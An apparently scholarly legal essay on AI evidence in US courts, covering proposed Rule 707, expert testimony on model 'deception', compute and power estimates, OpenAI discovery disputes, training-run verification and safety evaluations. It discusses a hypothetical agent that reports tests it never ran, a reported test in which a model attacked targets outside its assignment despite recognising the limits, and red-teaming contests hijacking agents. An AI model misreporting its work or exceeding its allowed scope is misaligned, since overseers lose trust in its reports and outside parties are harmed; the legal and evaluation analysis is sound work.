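In the United States, the problem arises when a party offers an AI system's conclusions without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the extreme example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, which he says no rule squarely prevents. The abstract of his article appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

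The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments.

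The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Furman reported that three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commentators thought that "machine-generated" covered too much, since it could include emails and faxes, and that the exception was too vague to help. Others feared that parties would learn from the rule how to introduce AI evidence without paying for an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage the unreliable evidence that the committee wanted to discourage.

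The committee's May 2026 redraft addresses many of these criticisms. It applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exception for simple instruments. It exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The proponent must give reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

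The accompanying note gives the judge a list of questions. Some concern access to the system, its records and the reproducibility of its output, all of which matter in cross-examination. The others are:

- Are the inputs good enough, and does the training data represent the people in this case?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it?
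- Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose?

The note also addresses the problem that led the English judge in Abbott to disregard an AI tool's output. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the proponent can overcome this if an expert explains how the developers trained the system and proves, for example with validation studies, that it seldom errs.

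Suppose OpenAI wanted to show the jury in a ChatGPT case its own monitoring system's figure that 99.8 per cent of conversations about self-harm were safe. If an office manager printed the figure and brought it to court, Rule 702 might not apply. Under the redraft, however, OpenAI would have to show how often the system misclassifies conversations, and would ordinarily need an expert to do it.

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, noted that under the redraft a party could "provide" an expert without calling that person to testify, for example by giving the judge an affidavit. The jury might then see the output with nobody there to question. The committee's note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes, which is a poor substitute for cross-examination. Another draft would have required an expert at trial, but that would have made Rule 707 almost the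 same as Rule 702.

The committee also disagreed about whether it needed a rule. Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, said that AI evidence without an expert was a problem that had yet to reach the courts. She thought judges could handle it under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that simply copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships, which is work an expert would normally do. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the department will often offer such evidence and defenders will often oppose it. But Rule 611 sets no standard of reliability, and that gap remains although it has caused little trouble so far.

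The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published testimony for its January hearing urging the committee to write standards specifically for machines instead of borrowing language about human experts. The committee's reporter objected that the same AI output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. The reporter had the better argument, because parties would choose whichever test was easier to pass.

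The definition of AI is the most serious remaining obstacle. The redraft uses Congress's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives that people set. Weather forecasting software and spam filters both seem to qualify. Baker Botts reported that experts at the committee's panel in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. A rule that applied to any software doing an expert's work would avoid this problem but revive the complaint that the 2025 text covered too much.

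The future of proposed Rule 707 is uncertain. In September, *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026) listed it only as a possible rule still under consideration. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). The committee has agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment. Furman said that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so Rule 707 presumably could not take effect before December 2029.

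Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer could not then repeat ChatGPT's verdict unless an exception applied. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and an AI system cannot be cross-examined. Bellin's proposal would still keep out the worst evidence quickly, without a hearing on how the system works. The exceptions would be harder to apply. For example, courts admit what people blurt out in shock because they have had little time to invent a lie, and this reasoning does not apply to a chatbot. A judge who wanted to admit useful AI output would probably ask how reliable it was, which is what Rule 707 would require.

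### May an expert say that a model "knew" or "deceived"?

Rule 707 would govern output that a party wants jurors to believe. An expert may instead want to explain why a model gave an answer that everyone agrees was false. Suppose an AI agent told a customer that it had tested a program, but the logs show that it never ran the tests. The expert could describe this at three levels.

| Level | What the expert might say | What could support it |
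|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent reported tests it had not run in 43 of 50 attempts | Logs and transcripts |
| Mechanism | Part of the model tracked whether the tests had run, and changing that part changed the report | Experiments on the model's internal workings |
| Mental state | The agent knew the report was false and meant to mislead the customer | No agreed test |

The opponent can check the statement about behaviour by reading the logs and repeating the attempts. To support the statement about mechanism, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Here the probe would predict whether the tests had run. Like the X-ray program that relied on signs of portable machines, a probe can rely on the wrong cue, such as confident wording. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the activity and seeing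 whether the model's report changes, just as Pfungst learned more by blocking the horse's view than by watching it perform.

Those experiments still don't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Perhaps most reports in its training data ended with "all tests passed", and the agent wrote those words out of something like habit. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that scientists should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a simpler one explains its behaviour. An expert on AI can apply this rule by changing the circumstances. If the agent makes the false report just as often when nothing depends on the tests, habit is a good explanation. If it does so mainly when an honest report would mean failing the task, the false report seems to serve a goal.

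Rule 704(b) bars experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime or of a defence. It does not stop an expert from saying that an AI model "knew" something, because a model is not a defendant. The rule also does not apply in civil cases, and the Supreme Court reads it narrowly. In Diaz v. United States (2024), Diaz had driven into California with methamphetamine hidden in her car and said she knew nothing about it. The Court held that an agent could testify that most couriers know what they are carrying, because the agent gave no opinion about Diaz herself.

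Rule 704(a) lets experts give opinions on the final question in a case, so the obstacles to testimony about a model's intentions are Rules 702 and 403. In 2004 a federal judge in New York, hearing lawsuits over the diabetes drug Rezulin, refused to let experts testify about the manufacturer's motives and intentions. Jurors can infer motives from documents and conduct as well as a scientist can. They know much less about AI models, so an expert is more useful there. But the expert needs a reliable way to identify a model's intentions, and there is no generally accepted method.

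There is a reasonable case for allowing these words anyway. People say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this way of talking is legitimate when it predicts behaviour well. AI researchers use "deception" as a technical term, and an expert who had to avoid it might confuse the jury. But jurors use these words to decide who is to blame. If an expert for the families says that ChatGPT "knew" a teenager was suicidal, jurors may infer that OpenAI's staff knew. A developer might benefit from the opposite mistake by testifying that its model "deceived" the safety team, as though a dishonest employee had caused the harm.

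Judges should let experts use "deceived" if they define it by facts the other side can check. For example, an expert could define it to mean that the model made a false statement, gave the correct answer when asked another way, and made the false statement more often when it helped the model complete its task. "Knew" and "intended" add little to this except blame, and a judge could reasonably exclude them under Rule 403.

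The families would lose very little if their expert did not testify about what the chatbot knew. The expert could testify, to use invented figures, that the teenager mentioned suicide in twelve conversations and that the same model labelled the transcripts "high risk" in 19 of 20 attempts. This would show that the system could have recognised the danger and that OpenAI could have built a safeguard on that ability. It would help to prove that the product was defective, and the jury would not have to decide whether a chatbot knows anything.

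### What a model's statements about itself can prove

Unlike a dog or an elephant, a chatbot can describe its own behaviour in fluent English, so a lawyer may want to ask it why it did something and show the jury the reply. The reply is probably not hearsay under the reasoning in *Washington*, because no person made it, but it may still be false.

A chatbot's reply is good evidence when the issue is what the chatbot said. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. As with the transcripts of Adam Raine's chats, the reply was useful evidence even if the chatbot was unreliable.

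A model's account of its own reasoning is much weaker evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation was plausible and matched what people write about addition, but not what the researchers had seen inside the model.

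An AI model's reports about itself can have some value. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. So it had some access to its own state, but too little for a court to rely on its reports. Newer models may do better, but a party would have to show this for the model in dispute.

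The wording of a question can also produce a confession. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent, "Did you lie about running the tests?" and it apologises and says yes. An expert should ask the same question in conversations where the agent did run the tests. If it confesses 70 per cent of the time after a false report and 60 per cent of the time after a true one, a confession is weak evidence that the report was false. If half of its reports were false, a confession would raise the probability that this one was false only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

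An opponent has one advantage with a model that it lacks with a human witness, because an expert can ask the model the same question a thousand times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers do not affect later ones. The committee's note on Rule 707 suggests that opponents could attack AI output by showing that it had been inconsistent. If a developer relied on its model's statement that it never encourages self-harm, the families' expert could ask about this in a thousand different ways, count the contradictions, and compare the statement with what the model wrote to users.

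## Evidence about training runs and the resources they use

A chatbot has no memory of its own training, so its answers about how its developer trained it are little more than guesses. Evidence about training has to come from records and from people who can explain them. A regulator might need it to show that a training run was large enough to bring a model under a safety law, and a publisher might need it to show that the developer copied its articles. People who live near a data centre might want to know how much power and water it uses.

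### What the records can show

| What the witness has to prove | Useful records | Who holds them | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run happened, and when | Job logs, which list each task the computers ran; checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | The developer, and the cloud company if the developer rented chips | A run may restart under a new name, and copying a file can change its date |
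| Which chips it used | Purchase, rental and shipping records | The developer, the cloud company and the chip maker | Some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work |
| How much compute it used | Speed measurements and counts of the text processed | The developer | The totals may leave out failed attempts or later training |
| What data it used | Data inventories, download records and the datasets | The developer and its data suppliers | An inventory may list a source that a filter later removed, or miss articles that arrived in someone else's collection |
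| How much power it used | Meter readings, bills and supply contracts | The utility and the data centre's owner | A meter usually covers the whole site, and a contract may state only a maximum |
| How much water it used | Meter readings and permits | The water supplier, the state and the data centre's owner | Use depends on the weather and the cooling system |

Most of these records can be admitted without testimony from the person who made each entry. Logs that a computer generates automatically are not hearsay, and Rule 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for records that a business routinely keeps, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. A spreadsheet that an engineer compiled after receiving a regulator's letter would be harder to admit because it is not a routine record.

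The opponent can also question the company itself. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company must choose someone to testify on its behalf and prepare that person to give the information it can reasonably find. The answers bind the company. According to Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), Vinnie Monaco, OpenAI's unprepared witness in the copyright litigation, had spent between two and five hours preparing and had spoken only to lawyers. When a lawyer asked him who knew how many times OpenAI had done a certain kind of work (redacted in the public version), he was not sure that any single person did.

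This could easily be true of training runs at a large developer, where many teams start their own jobs. That would not excuse the company, because the rule is meant to make it collect what its employees know separately. Wang warned that the court might treat some answers as OpenAI's own admissions. A developer would take a similar risk if it told a regulator's lawyers that it could not say how many large runs it had done.

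### Estimating the compute

Suppose a regulator's expert knows that a developer used 10,000 chips for 90 days. The usual estimate is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 1 because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the peak speed is 10^15 FLOP a second and utilisation is 0.4, the estimate is:

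10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The amount of computation used in training matters legally because two laws set thresholds for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10^26 FLOP.

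Utilisation is the easiest input to attack, because an outsider usually has to assume it. At 0.3 the estimate falls to 2.3 × 10^25, and at 0.5 it rises to 3.9 × 10^25. Both are above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Utilisation would have to be under 0.13 to bring the run below 10^25, and even perfect utilisation would give 7.8 × 10^25. The expert could therefore testify with confidence that the run was between the two thresholds, but the method doesn't support a claim that it used exactly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

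With 30,000 chips, however, the same range of utilisation gives between 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so whether California's law applies depends on the utilisation the expert assumes. In that case, a judge should expect the expert to use the developer's own speed measurements or explain why they were unavailable.

An expert can also miscalculate a training run's computation by using the wrong peak speed. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which are more precise. If the expert takes the 8-bit speed from a brochure, but engineers measured utilisation against the 16-bit speed, the estimate will be about twice as high as it should be.

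The parties may also disagree about what belongs in the total. SB 53 counts the original run and later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the original run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training used 2 × 10^25, the model crosses the threshold only if both count. Whether a particular job was further training of the same model is partly a legal question, so the expert should report the figures separately and let the court decide which to add.

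A second estimate uses the model's design and training data instead of the hardware used. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, so a model with 300 billion weights that trained on 17 trillion tokens would have needed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This method works if the model uses all its weights for every token, which many newer designs do not. Agreement between the two estimates would be good evidence that both are about right, because they come from different records.

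### Checking the estimate against electricity

The expert can also work out how much electricity the run should have used. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and cooling and electrical losses add another 20 per cent. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so:

10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2 × 2,160 hours ≈ 36 GWh

That is an average of about 17 megawatts (MW). If the developer says it used only 5,000 chips, its run should have used about 18 GWh. A utility bill for 36 GWh would leave half of the electricity unexplained. There might be an innocent explanation, such as another tenant in the same building, but the developer would have to give it.

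The check doesn't work if the expert calculates both figures from the developer's chip count, because they will agree even if the count is wrong. The electricity figure has to come from a meter. Even then, the expert can learn very little about utilisation from it, because a chip that is waiting for data can still draw a lot of power. Runs at 0.3 and 0.5 utilisation might have similar electricity bills.

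Comparing the electricity and compute figures would reveal undisclosed chips on the same meter, because they would raise the electricity figure but not the compute figure. It would not reveal chips in another data centre, which would be missing from both. If the developer had 5,000 more chips elsewhere, the true compute would be about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the expert's two figures for the first site would still match.

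The developer would need about 32,000 chips to pass 10^26 operations in 90 days at a utilisation of 0.4, so it would have to hide 22,000 of them. Those would draw about 37 MW, which a utility would notice. But the developer could rent them from a cloud company that serves hundreds of customers from one building, and the utility could not tell whose work they were doing. The expert would need the rental records as well as the electricity bill.

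### Power forecasts under cross-examination

Experts already testify about data centres' power use, mostly before state commissions that regulate electricity companies. They usually argue about future demand. These commissions generally do not apply Rule 702, and their members weigh the evidence themselves.

According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025), Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company, estimated in 2022 that it would need 400 MW of extra generation over seven years. By 2025 its estimate had risen to 8,500 MW. In the first half of that year, lawyers at the commission's hearings cross-examined 55 sworn witnesses over 64 hours.

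Robert Trokey, who directs the electricity section of the commission's staff, was one of them. In May he recommended cutting the company's forecast by 2,000 MW. He testified that Georgia Power had offered no empirical evidence that planned data centres were more likely to materialise than other industrial projects, according to Capitol Beat's *PSC staff disputes Georgia Power generating capacity request* (2025). The company's lawyer, Brandon Marzo, said the staff had ignored three data-centre projects. On cross-examination he called their findings "snap judgments" based on a small sample and warned that the cut could have "horrific impacts if wrong", as reported in AJC's *PSC, others question Georgia Power's forecast amid historic expansion* (2025). Trokey disagreed that the results would be horrific.

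Marzo's point about the sample was fair, because few large data centres had been open long enough to compare with the forecasts. But Georgia Power wanted customers to pay for new power plants based on those forecasts, and it knew more about the projects than Trokey did. In July the commission let the company propose at least 6,000 MW and said it might allow another 2,500 MW if the company proved the need. The commission also told its staff to develop better forecasting methods.

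The staff had stronger evidence by November. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) compared Georgia Power's successive forecasts with what had happened. The company expected its summer peak to rise from 17,288 MW in 2025 to 26,979 MW in 2031. But its forecasts for the next few years had generally fallen since 2023, and the one for the winter of 2027 had dropped by more than 1,000 MW. The witnesses blamed cancelled data centres and others that used less power than expected. Only about 1,900 MW of the company's request was backed by contracts under new rules that protect other customers if a data centre leaves.

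The staff advised the commission to approve only capacity backed by signed contracts, about a third of the request. Building everything requested could add $20 or more to a household's monthly bill, according to AJC's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). If the commissioners wanted to approve more, the staff suggested making the company wait for its money until the new customers were using the power.

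The public could check little of this. The published testimony replaces many figures with rows of Xs, including the share of growth from data centres. The commission had let Georgia Power treat its forecasting methods as trade secrets, according to Now Georgia's *PSC staff tells commission Georgia Power's request for new capacity could cost customers money*. Trokey and his colleagues could challenge the company because they had seen the figures, but a household that disagreed with both sides could not.

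On 10 December 2025 the staff and Georgia Power reached a settlement that let the company build everything it had asked for, nearly 10,000 MW. In return, according to Now Georgia's *Georgia Power's plan for powering data centers*, the company agreed to protect existing customers from resulting rate increases until 2031 if the data centres do not arrive. Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* adds that revenue from large customers must lower a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031.

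Trokey, who had opposed most of the request a month earlier, testified in favour of the deal, and the commission approved the expansion. His reason was that the deal protected customers if the forecast was wrong, not that he had come to believe the forecast. The experts' evidence seems to have changed who pays if the company is wrong, but not how much it builds.

The case also shows the risk of estimating compute from a planned data centre's power. Georgia Power's model of large customers covers commercial projects above 115 MW, so the 17 MW run in the earlier example would be far too small to appear as its own project. At 1.68 kilowatts per chip including overhead, 115 MW would run about 68,000 chips, which could perform roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at a utilisation of 0.4. But if the owner had filled only a quarter of the building, the figure would be about 5 × 10^25, and California's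 law would not apply. An expert should therefore use metered consumption wherever it exists.

Meta's data centre at Los Lunas, New Mexico, uses an average of 213.4 acre-feet of water a year (about 263 million litres), mainly for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026). The figure comes from a state water official's presentation in August 2026, and nobody cross-examined him on it as they would an expert at trial. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 65 million litres in 90 days, so an expert might assign 22 million litres to a 90-day training run that used a third of the site's chips. But cooling can take much more water in hot weather, so this estimate could be too low for a run in July and too high for one in January.

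### Searching OpenAI's training data

An expert would ideally search the training data to find out whether a developer trained on particular articles. In The New York Times's case against OpenAI, the parties have argued for more than two years about who could search the data and how.

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", tightly controlled computers in one room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could run their own searches. In November the publishers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI replied that the New York Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, which had wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive. It said in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that no data was lost and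 the Times only had to run its searches again. Whichever account is right, an expert who has to work on the opponent's computers should ask for a protective order that lets them keep dated copies of their results somewhere else.

On 9 July 2026 the Times and other publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They say Monaco's second deposition revealed that OpenAI had been able to search its data all along. In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff had started Project Giraffe, an effort to stop models from reciting training text. According to the motion, the staff had built tools that searched the training data for the publishers' articles and tested tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations for copied text.

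OpenAI had earlier argued that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers asked for, and that its tests addressed a related but different question. In its August response, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company called its conduct routine for a heavily contested case. The press has reported no ruling.

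Both sides could be partly right. A program that finds exact passages from a list of known articles is much simpler than one that finds everything the publishers ever wrote, including shortened or reformatted articles. OpenAI may have had the first and not the second. But the court was deciding in 2024 who should do the searching, and even a partial tool would have been important to that decision. The publishers have a strong complaint if OpenAI knew about the tool and did not disclose it. Most of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so it is hard to say more.

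Internal messages can provide evidence that a search cannot. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* reports that the publishers cite an exchange in which an OpenAI employee told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied, "ah nice." If the exchange is genuine and complete, it helps show how OpenAI obtained articles, but the publishers still need an expert to show which articles ended up in a particular model's training data.

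### The sample of chat logs

The publishers also want to prove how often ChatGPT reproduces their work in conversations, and the sample of 20 million conversations was meant to show this. A sample can represent billions of conversations only if it was chosen at random, and the publishers say that OpenAI spoiled the selection.

According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the sampled conversations because it had kept deleting chats after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at over two million, or 10 per cent of the sample, although their two figures add up to about 1.75 million.

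Replacing 10 per cent of a sample can bias it if the missing conversations differ from the rest. Suppose ChatGPT copied the publishers' text in one of every 10,000 surviving conversations but in ten of every 10,000 missing ones. The true rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in every 10,000, almost twice what the sample shows. Users choose which chats to delete, so there is a real chance that deleted chats differ from the others, and nobody can now measure the difference.

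OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, which an AI tool had applied to remove personal information. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the parties had to finish gathering evidence. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, so searching for them would miss relevant conversations.

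In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). When the publishers asked in May about one set of 78 million, OpenAI said it had been available on the inspection computers since April 2025. OpenAI had previously objected that these sets were incomplete and unrepresentative. The objection had some merit, because 78 million conversations collected by June 2023 cannot show what ChatGPT did in 2024. The publishers themselves say the sets contain no examples of ChatGPT looking up news articles online to answer a question, a practice they also complain about. But the sets would give the publishers many more conversations from before the filter than the sample of 20 million, which the parties meant to represent ChatGPT's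 output as a whole.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, tell jurors that the company deleted billions of others, and find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. Barring OpenAI from using the sample seems proportionate if the allegations are true, because a party should not benefit from a sample it has distorted. The finding of copying would go much further, because it would settle the main factual question without any measurement, even though the publishers cannot show what the deleted conversations contained.

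They still want to use the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works. One genuine conversation can prove that ChatGPT can copy an article, but proving how often it does requires a representative sample, so their position is less inconsistent than it sounds.

OpenAI says that it won a motion in October 2026 over a key study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for without disclosing it, and that the plaintiffs then withdrew the study. The cost of these disputes also limits who can bring such a case, since a small newspaper could not afford to spend what the Times has. The Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies by July, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

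### Verifying a training run

Much of this trouble arises because one side holds all the records. Researchers have proposed ways to check a training run without trusting the developer, mostly so that rival governments could verify an agreement to limit AI. In an influential 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would store occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that the developer's records accounted for those snapshots.

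A verifier can check a developer's account of a training run by re-running part of it. The developer keeps its checkpoints, data, code and settings. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints at random, trains on the declared data from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends doing this in a data centre that both sides trust.

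Suppose the developer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them. A verifier who re-ran 20 intervals would miss all the falsified ones about 36 per cent of the time, while one who re-ran 60 would miss them all less than 5 per cent of the time. Re-running 60 would take the original 10,000 chips a little over five days. But if the developer had falsified only one interval, 60 checks would find it 6 per cent of the time.

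This is the method most likely to satisfy Rule 702 now, because the opponent can repeat it and the expert can calculate the chance of missing a false record. Its main weakness is that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and the differences grow as training continues. The expert would need to set in advance how closely the results must match, and to have tested that limit on runs known to be honestly reported and runs known to be falsely reported. A match would show that the declared run could have produced the model, but would give no information about runs the developer did not declare.

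**Checking the data.** In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to test whether a developer had used the data it declared. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has just trained on, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the developer says came just before it. An expert could use this test to support an opinion that the developer used a large declared dataset. The test would be much weaker evidence that the developer had never used a particular article, because one article among trillions of words may have no detectable effect on the model. The expert in the Mosaic case faces a similar difficulty in showing that a model memorised a book.

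A developer may need to prove, for example, that it never trained a model above a legal threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that it could do so by verifying every job its data centres ran and showing that together these jobs used the full capacity, leaving none for a secret run.

The developer could rule out a secret run of a given size without accounting for all its chip-hours. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP at a utilisation of 0.4 takes about 6.9 million of them. If the developer can account for more than 68 per cent of its chip-hours, too few remain for such a run. A careful opponent would say that a secret run might be more efficient. The developer would have to account for 74 per cent at a utilisation of 0.5, and 87 per cent at the theoretical maximum.

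The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends completely on the number of chips. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips would issue certificates for the work they did, and the verifier would compare the total with a chip count obtained separately. A court would probably accept the method if that count came from sales and rental records, and should reject it if the only source was the developer. The verifier must also be sure that each job was what the developer said it was. The same paper points out that a developer could disguise a model or its training data as harmless files passing in and out of the computers.

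A physical limit would avoid some of these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes dividing chips into small groups, with connections between the groups too slow for them to train one large model together. An engineer could measure the connection speed and explain it to a jury. Opposing counsel would ask whether newer training methods that need less communication could get around the limit, and the engineer would need to have tested those methods.

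*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains a model and records the model, data and settings during training. It computes a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also signs the record cryptographically. A verifier can later check the signature and compare the hashes. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images, all far smaller than a modern chatbot.

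A valid signature would be good evidence that nobody had changed the record since the system made it, and Rule 902(14) already lets parties authenticate copied data in this way. The signature would not show that the record was complete, because a developer could send one run through the signing system and carry out another elsewhere. A hash also would not reveal what a dataset contained, so a publisher's expert would still need to search the data.

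Some of these schemes depend on new security features that would monitor a chip's activity and issue tamper-resistant records of it. These records could eventually be better evidence than a developer's own logs, but an expert who relied on them today would have trouble showing that the method is reliable. The judge would want to know how often the hardware missed a hidden training run and how often it raised a false alarm, and the expert could not answer until somebody had installed it in working data centres and tried to cheat it.

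## Safety evaluations as evidence

Training records show how a developer made a model, but most lawsuits over AI concern what the model did afterwards. To prove that a model is or isn't dangerous, a party usually needs a safety evaluation and an expert to explain the result.

Evaluations differ in what they can prove. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, launched in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It scored 100 per cent on another benchmark, ExploitBench, which therefore can no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

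In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model break its rules, and the result depends on how hard they try. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. A single attempt succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time, and ten attempts were nearly always enough, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. In March 2026 Gray Swan reported that 464 testers in a later contest had found weaknesses in all 13 models.

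A study of deployed use looks at what happened when people worked with the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when the company's staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests.

OpenAI could not use a benchmark to prove that ChatGPT rarely harms people, and the families suing it could not prove that harm is common by citing a reply that took a tester fifty attempts to get.

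### From a score to an opinion

An expert who moves from a test score to an opinion about a harm must show, among other things, that the test measures the trait the expert names. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. The model completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When the researchers said that anything not listed was off limits, it did this much less often. OpenAI's lawyer could argue that the test measured how the model reads vague instructions, not whether it breaks rules. But the model often recognised the limits in its written reasoning and went past them anyway.

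The version the expert tested must also behave like the one people used, which had the company's instructions and filters in place. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the developer interface and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT.

An expert's opinion that a model cannot do something is sound only if the tester drew out the model's full ability. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack in ten minutes might succeed in a day with better tools. Because a low score shows only that the model could do at least that much, the expert has to explain why a more determined tester would not have gotten a better result.

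Finally, the trait an evaluation measures has to be relevant to the alleged harm. In Gray Swan's latest results, one kind of good behaviour was a poor predictor of another. OpenAI's newest model cheated least on tasks, but two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions. Neither result would help a jury decide whether a chatbot encouraged a suicide.

If an expert is 80 per cent sure of each of the four steps, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 per cent (0.8^4). Under Rule 702, the judge considers each requirement separately, so an opinion like this could reach the jury even though it is probably wrong. The opposing lawyer should show the jury this calculation.

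### What zero failures can prove

Suppose OpenAI's expert testifies that a chatbot gave no dangerous reply in 300 test conversations. If its true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is about 1 per cent, which allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

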